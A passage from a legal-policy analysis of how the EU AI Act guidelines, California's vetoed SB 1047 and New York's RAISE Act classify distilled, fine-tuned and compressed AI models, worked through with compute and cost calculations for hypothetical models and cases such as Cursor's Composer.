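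The second reading seems better for Student. The Commission mentions distillation to explain why models are hard to delimit, but it does not rule that every distilled model is part of its teacher. "Development of the model" also suggests that something of the original carries over, and Student contains none of Teacher's weights. If the company had instead pruned Teacher and repaired the damage by distillation, the result would start from Teacher's weights and would fairly clearly be part of Teacher. The Commission offers no test for students between these cases, which take a few layers from the teacher and then train on trillions of tokens. It also does not specify how large a training run must be to count as "large".

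If Student counts as part of Teacher, it has systemic risk because Teacher does, and publishing its training data would not change that. The company probably couldn't argue that Student falls short of the most advanced models, because it would have to show the same for Teacher. But the company would only have to update Teacher's documents. If Student is a separate model, it needs its own notification, documentation, training-data summary and risk assessment, based on its own total of 1.12×10^25 FLOP. The company could then contest the classification, or publish the data and drop below the threshold. A company with many students far below 10^25 FLOP would prefer to treat them as separate models, while one whose students are well above it might prefer to treat them as part of their teacher and keep one set of documents.

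### Changes by another company

When someone other than the original provider changes a model, the Commission borrows from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. This "downstream modifier" becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Clifford Chance notes that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a new model and says only that the modifier is its provider.

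It isn't always clear who has modified a model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who uploads documents to the first company's fine-tuning service might therefore not be a downstream modifier, and the change would then be part of Teacher's lifecycle.

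The Commission chose a relative bar because the same change costs more on a larger model. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a modifier who trains all the weights crosses the bar when

6 × parameters × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

The number of parameters cancels, so to become the provider, the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did. For Teacher, that is about 13.3 trillion tokens. The threshold would be the same for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same 40 trillion tokens, although the compute would be 500 times smaller. The Commission wanted this equal treatment so that the lower threshold for small models would not discourage people from modifying them. It also means that modifiers can train on more tokens before becoming the provider when the original provider used more data. If Teacher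 had been trained on only 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would have been 3.3 trillion.

### Outside fine-tune passes one test and fails the other

The teacher model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train, so the compute threshold is one third of that, or 4×10^25 FLOP. An outside developer's fine-tune used 5×10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, so the developer does not become a provider under the compute test.

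That assumes the maker of Outside fine-tune knows how much compute was used to train Teacher. If a modifier can't be expected to know this figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. Outside fine-tune used about 50% more compute than the 3.3×10^24 figure, so a company that couldn't know or estimate Teacher's training compute would become a provider by doing the same fine-tuning.

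The fallback is strict because it is set as if Teacher had only just reached 10^25 FLOP. Teacher used twelve times that much, so the fallback is a twelfth of the real threshold. It also fails to treat large and small models equally, as the relative test was meant to do, because 3.3×10^24 FLOP is enough to train Teacher on 1.1 trillion tokens but a model a tenth of the size on 11 trillion.

The company behind Outside fine-tune should usually be able to avoid the fallback. It has the weights, so it can count the 500 billion parameters and only needs to estimate how many tokens Teacher was trained on. If Teacher was trained on 5 trillion tokens, the company's 5×10^24 FLOP would be exactly a third of the original compute. Credible evidence of a higher token count would put the company below the one-third threshold. Modifiers without the weights would find this harder to estimate, but the Commission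 may not treat them as modifiers.

The Act gives modifiers little help in finding the original model's training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must document its computational resources for the authorities. In the documentation for companies that build on the model, the Commission lists items such as architecture, parameters and the origin of the training data, but not compute. A licensee would be wise to ask for the figure in its contract.

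### Changes below the bar

An outsider who makes Compressed copy will almost never reach the threshold. Rounding 500 billion weights takes on the order of 10^12 operations. Running a million tokens of sample text through the model to choose scaling factors would add 2 × (5×10^11) × 10^6, or 10^18, operations. This is tens of millions of times less than 4×10^25 and millions of times less than the fallback. Only a developer who then retrained the compressed model on trillions of tokens would get close.

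Because the compute test is only an indicator, the Commission could still find that compression had changed the model significantly. That would be hard to argue from capabilities, which compression tends to reduce. It would be slightly easier to argue from systemic risk, since the Act's definition mentions a model's reach, and a file a quarter of the size can run on far more machines.

In Outside student, by contrast, the rival is the provider of a new model in the ordinary way, because it never modified Teacher. It bought text and trained its own weights in its own pre-training run. Treating distillation from bought text as a modification would lead to the absurd result that nobody counts as the provider of the rival's 70-billion-parameter model, because the rival's 6.3×10^24 FLOP is less than a third of Teacher's compute.

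The same logic applies to DeepSeek's small distilled models. For the one-third test, the original is the Qwen or Llama model whose weights DeepSeek changed, not the teacher, R1. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would come to 8 billion tokens, far less than a third of the trillions that a modern base model trains on.

| Model | Who made it | Does its maker become the provider of a new or modified model? |
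|---|---|---|
| Teacher | First company | Yes, through its own pre-training run |
| Student | First company | Unsettled, but probably a new model; the first company is the provider either way |
| Compressed copy | First company | No, it is still Teacher |
| Compressed copy | An outsider | Almost certainly not |
| Outside fine-tune | Another company | No if it can estimate Teacher's compute, yes if it can't |
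| Outside student | A rival | Yes, through its own pre-training run |

The Commission doesn't say who is responsible for a modified model when the changes fall below the threshold for making the modifier its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. If no one updates the documentation, the firm argues, it could omit biases and risks introduced by fine-tuning on new data. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Orrick therefore recommends contracts with reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines that the modifier causes.

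Contracts are a poor solution for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider that restricts modification may lose the Act's open-source exemptions, although the Commission allows proportionate safety terms. This matters less to Teacher's maker, because a model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for those exemptions anyway. But it can't realistically keep track of thousands of strangers' versions.

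Orrick also sees an exception in which a licensee becomes the provider by selling the modified model under its own name or trademark. The firm bases this on the Blue Guide, and it fits the Act's definition of a provider. It is harder to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider *only* if the change is significant. A company that sold a compressed copy under its own name would be a good test of which view prevails.

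The Commission doesn't specify whether a company that modifies a model repeatedly must add its changes together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they must. Eight rounds of training the size of Outside fine-tune's would bring its maker exactly to 4×10^25 FLOP, and any further training would exceed that threshold. If eight different companies did one round each, each starting from the previous company's weights, it is even less clear what the "original model" would be for the last of them.

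### What a modifier has to do

When a modifier becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification. The modifier adds information about its changes to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

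The limit is sensible because the original provider has already documented the rest of the model, and a modifier usually cannot know what went into the original training data. The Commission also presents the limit as support for innovation, since a company can build on someone else's model without having to document all of it.

When the original model has systemic risk, the modifier's duties are much heavier, because the Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk and its provider takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that such a large modification can be expected to change the risk significantly, in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The maker of Outside fine-tune would also have the full duties if the fallback applied.

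There is also a practical reason not to limit these duties to the modification. A company can list its new training data separately from the old, but it can't test 5×10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning for dangerous abilities separately from the model it changed, because the new training may combine with the model's existing knowledge. The AI Office's April 2025 draft explicitly required the modifier to assess the systemic risk of the whole modified model anew, using whatever information it could get about the original.

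The July text says only that the modifier must comply with the systemic-risk obligations. Recital 109 refers to the obligations of general-purpose providers without excepting systemic risk, so a modifier could argue that even its risk assessment should cover only its own changes. The Commission evidently disagrees, and the risk assessment would be of little use under any other reading.

### Cheap changes can be dangerous

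The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that a modifier can change a model's risks with very little compute. For example, a company could train Teacher on text about pathogens using 5×10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what Outside fine-tune used. That is enough for about 1.7 billion tokens, which is a lot of text on one subject, but it is only 1/8,000 of the threshold.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) note that fine-tuning could make a model highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, or erase its knowledge of them, and that this might alter its systemic-risk status. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), the wider project informed the guidelines.

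Their own proposal is to measure how far a model's behaviour has changed. An evaluator would test the original and the modified model, give each a score in four broad cognitive domains, and add up the differences:

distance = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

If a model scored 5 in every domain before a modification and 6, 5, 4 and 5 after it, the distance would be 2. The modified model would count as distinct if the distance exceeded a limit. The researchers leave that limit to policymakers because they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. When successive modifications keep moving each ability in the same direction, their distances add up, so a company could not avoid the limit by working in small steps.

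It would work less well for the pathogen example, because a change in one narrow subject might barely move four broad scores. The researchers also describe comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can detect narrow changes, but only in subjects the evaluator thought to test. They add that a model's propensities, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same.

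Compute is least useful for measuring compression. Pacchiardi and colleagues mark it as inapplicable to quantization and suggest using the strength of the compression instead, such as the number of bits per weight. For fine-tuning, they accept compute as one possible proxy but want experiments to establish how well it predicts changes in behaviour, since some methods achieve much more per operation than others.

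The Commission answers that the criterion is "primarily forward-looking". It accepts that few modifications meet it at present, expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute, and says it may change its approach. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the rule applies to almost nobody. But it doesn't really answer the objection about changes that use little compute, which would stay below the threshold however much compute other modifiers used.

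A better defence is that the original provider is responsible for handling small changes. The Commission justifies the bar partly by saying that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should include them in its risk assessment. For an open-weight Teacher, that would mean testing before release how easily someone could fine-tune it for harmful purposes. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will arrive soon.

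The Commission could also use its general test to declare a dangerous change significant even if it took little compute. Its publications are inconsistent about the one-third threshold. The guidelines and the Service Desk treat it as an indication, while the *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also reported the figure as a condition. A small company that read only the FAQ could reasonably conclude that its 5×10^21 FLOP of pathogen training left it with no duties as a provider.

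### The April 2025 draft used fixed bars

The AI Office's draft also used a one-third test, but based it on the legal thresholds rather than the original model's compute. The bars were therefore the same for every model, at about 3×10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3×10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. Outside fine-tune would have exceeded both, whether or not its maker knew anything about Teacher. The final version keeps the fixed figures only as a fallback, and the lower one is now ten times higher because the threshold for general-purpose models rose. Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts wrongly treats the threshold as unchanged.

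The draft applied the same thresholds to the original provider. The AI Office distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". If a provider used more than 3×10^21 FLOP to modify its own model, the result would have been a distinct model that needed its own documentation and training-data summary. Above 3×10^24 FLOP, it would presumptively also have needed a separate systemic-risk assessment. Almost any serious retraining would have exceeded the lower threshold, so a flagship model could have legally become a new model every few weeks. The Commission dropped this part of the draft in July.

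The draft was clearer about Student. In it, the AI Office said that another large pre-training run by the same company produced a distinct model. Even as a modification of Teacher, Student would have needed its own documentation, because its 1.2×10^24 FLOP of training was 400 times the lower threshold. The final text removed that fallback and left open whether Student is a distinct model or a modification.

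The Commission also removed a draft rule for models that cross the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP when someone other than the original provider modifies them. Suppose an original model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and an outsider adds 2.5×10^24, bringing the total to 1.05×10^25. Under the draft, the outsider would have taken on the full systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, the original figure. Under the final guidelines, the outsider doesn't meet the criterion for becoming a provider, because the modification used 31% of the original compute, which is less than the required third. The original provider never had to assess the model's systemic risk either, because it released the model below the threshold. The same gap exists for any original trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since a modification using just under a third of the original compute can bring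 the total above the threshold.

The AI Office wrote in the draft that it assumed no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk, and that few or none reached the higher threshold.

### Cursor's Composer models

Less than a year later, in March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and hadn't said so. The origin came out after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor's modification seems to be far above the threshold.

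Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. If Robinson's figures count compute roughly as the Commission does, the modification used three times the original model's compute, which is nine times the Commission's threshold. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which is built on the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, or more than five times the original model's compute.

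The Composer models may even have passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Digital Applied reports that Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters active for each token, that comes to about 3×10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took at least as much compute and accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is at least 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The same calculation gives at least 2×10^25 for Composer 2.5. Both estimates are rough, and the one for Composer 2 is close enough to the threshold that a different way of counting compute could put it below.

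Cursor's best argument would be that Composer, as a coding model, isn't general-purpose. In its April draft, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one too narrow to qualify. The Commission left that example out of the July guidelines, which count code as a form of text. Composer also started from a general-purpose model and probably kept much of that model's range.

If Cursor is a provider, it would have to publish a summary of the data it used for the modification. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so it could settle a case like this without a public decision. Other companies that modify models would then learn little about their own legal position.

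## California's vetoed SB 1047: a legal category for copies and fine-tuned versions

California's Senate Bill 1047 remains the fullest attempt to make derived models a separate legal category. It would have put rules for modified models in the statute itself, whereas the EU left them to the Commission's guidelines. The bill would have created a category called "covered model derivative" and given the original developer duties for the models in it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 and the legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

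The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

### Two routes to being a covered model

The duties began with a "covered model". In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could qualify in two ways:

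1. A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
2. A developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

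Teacher took 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so it meets the bill's compute test. But at Heim and Koessler's prices it cost only $84 million, so the bill would not have applied to it or to anything made from it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* assumes that any run above 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million at the time, but that was uncertain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cites a rough estimate of $70 million for such a run, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the higher price, Teacher cost $132 million and is a covered model. The comparison uses that price because at the lower one none of the five models would fall under the bill.

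Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the second route applied only to models whose original training used more than 10^26 operations. On their reading, a developer who trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and later added 2×10^25 would have stayed outside the bill. This reading may be too generous to the developer, because the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a *covered* model or its derivative. Further training of a smaller model was arguably ordinary training, and would have counted towards the first route.

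### Four kinds of derivative

A covered model derivative was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Including the first kind closed a loophole. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an earlier version of the bill exempted derivatives from most of the requirements without specifying that someone else had to own them. A developer could have copied its own model to different machines and claimed the exemption. The committee's amendments in June made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

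A compressed copy is a derivative of the second kind because compression isn't fine-tuning. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, and rounding the weights needs no data. Running sample text through the model to choose scaling factors would hardly count as fine-tuning. The category is the same whether the original developer or someone else compresses the model.

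Outside fine-tune is harder to classify because the third kind of derivative has a $10 million cost threshold. Its maker used 5×10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute limit, at a cost of about $5.5 million. That is too little compute to make it a new covered model, but read literally, the bill doesn't count it as a derivative either, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million.

This was almost certainly a drafting slip. The committee's June text had no cost condition on fine-tuning. A $10 million threshold was added in later amendments, which Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The threshold was meant to guarantee that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations. A cost condition on becoming a developer was enough to guarantee this. The drafters repeated the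 condition in the definition of a derivative, which also removed the cheapest and most common fine-tunes from the original developer's responsibility.

A court could have avoided the problem. The bill required courts to construe it liberally, and a fine-tuned copy in use nearly always runs with other software, so it might have counted as the fourth kind of derivative. But a company facing a penalty would surely have argued for a literal reading.

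### What the original developer owed

Some of the developer's duties would have covered only the derivatives it controlled. It would have had to secure them, report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours and be able to shut them down. If Teacher's weights were public, the first company would not have needed a way to shut down a stranger's Compressed copy.

Other duties had no such limit. Before releasing Teacher, the company would have had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards that stopped the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and to ensure that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. Its testing plan would have had to cover derivatives and later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It could not have released Teacher if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or "materially enable"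 a critical harm.

A developer that had already filed a compliance statement for the original model did not need to file another for a derivative, so in this respect the bill treated the derivative as a version of the original. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the original model's compute cost (about $13 million for Teacher), or 30% for later violations (about $40 million). The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access, so Orrick's advice for the EU, that providers should make modifiers pay for the fines they cause, would probably not have worked in California.

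Above the fine-tuning limit, in the committee's words, responsibility "switches over" to the fine-tuner, who became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties. The original developer kept some responsibility, because its safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

To reach California's limit of 3×10^25 operations, a developer would have had to train Teacher on 10 trillion more tokens, compared with 13.3 trillion under the EU's one-third rule. California's limit was the same for every model, so for a model trained with 5×10^26 operations, it would have been only 6% of the original compute. With a fixed limit, fine-tuners would not have needed to calculate a fraction of the original compute, which they might not know.

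The bill's sponsors also explained how it would treat a model modified by several companies in turn, a question the EU has left unsettled. According to Calvin, nobody would have had obligations unless they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. If eight companies had each added one round of training the size of Outside fine-tune's, none of them would have had obligations. Calvin expected ordinary common-law rules to stop companies from deliberately splitting up a training run.

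The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning by other people. It compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning samples. The committee put those samples at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. Its remedy was to let regulators change the threshold from 2027. But the $10 million floor added later would have limited how far they could lower it, since $10 million bought about 9×10^24 operations at the higher 2024 price. An outside developer fine-tuning a model would have used fewer operations than even that.

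### Why Student escapes

Every kind of derivative is a copy of a covered model, and Student isn't a copy, because it contains none of Teacher's weights.

Student is also much too small to be a covered model in its own right. Its training alone cost about $1.3 million. Even if Teacher's writing counted, as it does in the EU, the total would be roughly a ninth of the compute limit and about $12 million, an eighth of the cost limit.

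Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the derivative category "could have included model reuse", their term for distillation and similar methods, either as a modification unrelated to fine-tuning or as a combination with other software. This is hard to square with the text. Someone who modifies a copy ends up with a modified copy, whereas distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and produces something else. Their reading works better for a student that starts as a pruned Teacher, because that is a copy someone has cut down and retrained. (The retraining would be fine-tuning, though, and if it cost only $1.3 million it would fall into the same gap as Outside fine-tune.)

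An earlier draft, dated 5 June, defined a derivative model more openly, as one "that is a derivative of another artificial intelligence model". It gave copies as examples and excluded any "entirely independently trained" model. Student learned everything from text that Teacher generated, so it would be odd to call its training entirely independent. Derivatives were then exempt from most requirements, but the first company would have had to account for dangerous ones in Teacher's safety protocol. The committee's rewrite later that month replaced the open definition with the closed list of copies. Its stated purpose was to stop developers from avoiding the rules by copying models, and the exclusion of distilled students looks like a side effect.

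California's attorney general would still have had one argument against the first company. The bill excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software, "including other models", only if the covered model had not materially contributed. If Student had learned from Teacher's text how to design a pathogen, the attorney general could have argued that Teacher materially enabled the result. The argument would have been much weaker for Outside student, which took only 0.3% of its training text from Teacher.

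| Model | Status under the final text | Who would have had duties for it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Covered model, if it cost over $100 million | First company |
| Student | Neither covered model nor derivative | Nobody |
| Compressed copy | Derivative | First company, with shutdown only for copies it controls |
| Outside fine-tune | Neither on a literal reading, probably meant to be a derivative | First company, if it is a derivative |
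| Outside student | Neither covered model nor derivative | Nobody |

### The fight over open-weight models

Much of the opposition came from people who build on published models. The venture capital firm a16z said the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that start-ups feared companies like Meta would stop publishing weights to reduce their liability, leaving firms that couldn't afford to train their own models with nothing to build on. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the committee, argued that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm, not with a developer who could neither foresee nor block it.

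Critics had a strong case against the early drafts. Before June, the bill set no amount of fine-tuning after which the original developer was no longer responsible for the resulting model. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered this its biggest flaw, because a company that released weights could have been liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

Wiener first responded with a relative limit. Under the 5 June amendments, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's compute. For Teacher, that limit is 3×10^25 FLOP, the same as the fixed figure that later replaced it. The amendments also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had passed 25%. The EU also has a relative limit, but it doesn't require developers to provide this information.

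The June amendments also narrowed the shutdown requirement, but complaints about "kill switches" continued. In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around a model its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, correctly replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, not to those it had released openly. Lofgren also objected that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for downstream misuse. This objection was stronger, because the duty to build in safeguards did extend to derivatives outside the developer's control.

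The August amendments reduced that liability without removing it. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and made them liable only for harms that their own model caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, a malicious actor modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. The original developer would not be liable if that person could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch.

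Some critics wanted any fine-tuning to end the original developer's responsibility. Mowshowitz objected that this would mean having no rules for open models, since a developer could add safety measures that anyone could easily undo. His objection seems right for small changes. If a stranger can remove Teacher's safeguards with a few hundred dollars of training, nearly all of the resulting danger comes from what the first company built, and only that company could have tested for it before release. The argument gets weaker as the fine-tuner does more of the work, which is a reason to limit the original developer's responsibility at some point, though not necessarily at a threshold as high as 3×10^25 operations.

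### The performance test and the veto

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small model like Student might have met this test if its teacher was very good, and more such models would have met it as training methods improved.

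The test would have been hard to apply. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that perhaps nobody had built. The test also depended on what one could expect from a given amount of compute. Student's maker could have argued that nobody expects such performance from 1.2×10^24 FLOP, although a company that knew where the training text came from might well expect it.

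Wiener dropped the test in June for a different reason. Critics feared it would cover smaller models over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and Transformer's *Wiener* quotes the senator as "not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models". He replaced the test with the $100 million floor. A model had previously needed to meet only one of two tests and now had to meet both, so the bill's coverage would have shrunk as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz thought the change severely weakened the bill and noted that the draft already exempted models without hazardous capabilities.

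Three months later, Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it left out smaller models. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings or used sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

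Newsom's point about small models is a sound criticism of the final text, which placed no duties on anyone for Student, even though Student might have most of Teacher's dangerous knowledge. It is a weaker reason for a veto, because the veto left Teacher unregulated too. The legislature had also removed the one test that might have covered models like Student, after complaints that it would cover them. Newsom did not mention derivatives or open-weight models. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year, while New York's legislators explicitly named distillation in their own bill.

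## New York's RAISE Act: a clause that names knowledge distillation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The act's definition of a regulated model named distillation, and it covered some models distilled from a flagship model even when their own training took far less than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't mention distillation.

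The 2025 Act had much the same purpose as SB 1047. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### How the clause changed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. That version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one that met those thresholds.

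The bill defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition stayed the same in every version until the 2026 rewrite.

At first, a distilled model could count as a frontier model however little it cost to make. In the March text and the New York State Senate's first amended version, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to 3 June, a $5 million figure appeared only in the definition of a "large developer". Large developers had duties for every frontier model they released. Even for a distilled model that cost a few hundred dollars, they would have had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records for five years after withdrawing the model.

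The 9 June version moved the $5 million threshold into the distillation clause, so that a distilled model counted only if its own compute cost exceeded that amount. It also narrowed "compute cost" from the cost of compute used "in training a model" to the cost of compute used "in the final training run". The legislature passed this version three days later, and Hochul later signed it.

| Version | Distilled models covered | What "compute cost" included |
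|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | All that met the definition | Compute used in training the model |
| 3 June 2025 | All that met the definition | Compute used in training the model |
| 9 June 2025, signed 19 December | Those costing more than $5 million | Compute used in the final training run |
| Amendment signed 27 March 2026 | None | No cost test |

### What counted as distillation

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that come with the right answer. Training on text generated by Teacher or on Teacher's probabilities fits this description. Reinforcement learning in which Teacher only grades the student's answers probably doesn't fit, although the student still learns from a larger model. Compressed copy is outside the definition because rounding weights isn't a learning technique.

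The bill didn't specify how to measure "smaller". Parameter count is the natural choice, and Student is smaller than Teacher on any measure. But a mixture-of-experts student with 600 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, would be larger than Teacher by total parameters and much smaller by active parameters. A student exactly as large as its teacher fell outside the definition, however closely it copied the teacher. This gap matters because, as Lu and Liu found, a teacher doesn't have to be bigger than its student to be useful.

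"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is harder to pin down. The legislature named no tests and no margin, and it didn't specify whether all of the larger model's capabilities mattered or only some. Student might match Teacher at school mathematics and know far fewer obscure facts. If a student had to be similar in everything, the clause would have covered very few models, since developers usually accept some loss of ability in exchange for a cheaper model. If similarity in one subject was enough, it would have covered nearly all of them. The most sensible reading is probably that the capabilities relevant to critical harm are the ones to compare, so that a student with Teacher's knowledge of pathogens would qualify even if it wrote worse essays. But the wording doesn't clearly support this. (The timing, at least, was workable. The duties applied before release and not before training, so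 the developer would have had a finished model to test.)

The definition also set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the larger model. Only 0.3% of Outside student's training text came from Teacher, but the rival still used a larger model's output to train it, which literally fits the definition if Outside student was about as capable as Teacher. The rival's best argument is that the clause covered models "produced by" distillation, and such a small share can hardly have produced the model. This seems right if the bought text was ordinary prose scattered through the training data, but it is less convincing if the rival bought worked solutions and trained on them last, since DeepSeek improved its small models a great deal with only 800,000 samples.

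The clause also did not require the distiller to know where its data came from. The omission could be deliberate, since the drafters did write "knowingly" into the Act's rule on false statements. Read strictly, the clause might then have covered a developer who collected web pages without realising that a frontier model had written some of them. A court would probably have avoided that result, because "applying" distillation to a model suggests doing it on purpose.

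Even someone who deliberately distilled a model might not have known that the teacher was a frontier model, because that depended on its training cost, which companies rarely publish. The March version would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general, but not to customers, and the 3 June version dropped this requirement. Unlike one draft of SB 1047, the RAISE Act didn't require developers to share such information with the people who built on their models.

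A company could also have avoided the clause by distilling twice. The clause required the teacher to be a frontier model because of its own training, not because it was a distilled model. If the first company had distilled Teacher into a model of 100 billion parameters and then distilled that model into Student, Student's immediate teacher would not have met the 10^26 test. The attorney general could have argued that Student still learned from Teacher indirectly, but the wording would have favoured the company.

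### Whether Teacher's writing counts towards the $5 million

The Act priced compute at average published cloud prices in the United States at the start of training. Suppose that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost $2 an hour and that the chip ran at 40% of its peak speed, which is just under 10^15 operations a second. It would then perform about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, and

cost in dollars = operations ÷ (7.1×10^17)

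On these assumptions, training Teacher cost about $169 million. Training Student cost about $1.7 million, and generating text for it with Teacher cost about $14 million. Training Outside student cost about $9 million.

Whether Teacher counts as a frontier model depends on the assumed price per chip-hour. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, Teacher cost less than $100 million, so it would not have been a frontier model, and no model distilled from it could have been one either. Its cost reaches $100 million at about $1.19 per chip-hour.

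Student cost $1.7 million or $15.7 million, depending on whether the data Teacher generated counts. It probably doesn't under the text that Hochul signed, because Teacher generated it before Student's final training run began. That would put Student below the $5 million floor. Student's own training would have exceeded the floor only with about 30 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, or at a chip price of nearly $6 an hour. The wording of March and early June was more open to counting the data, but the clause had no floor then, so Student would have qualified anyway if it was capable enough. The 9 June revision added the floor and probably excluded most of Student's cost.

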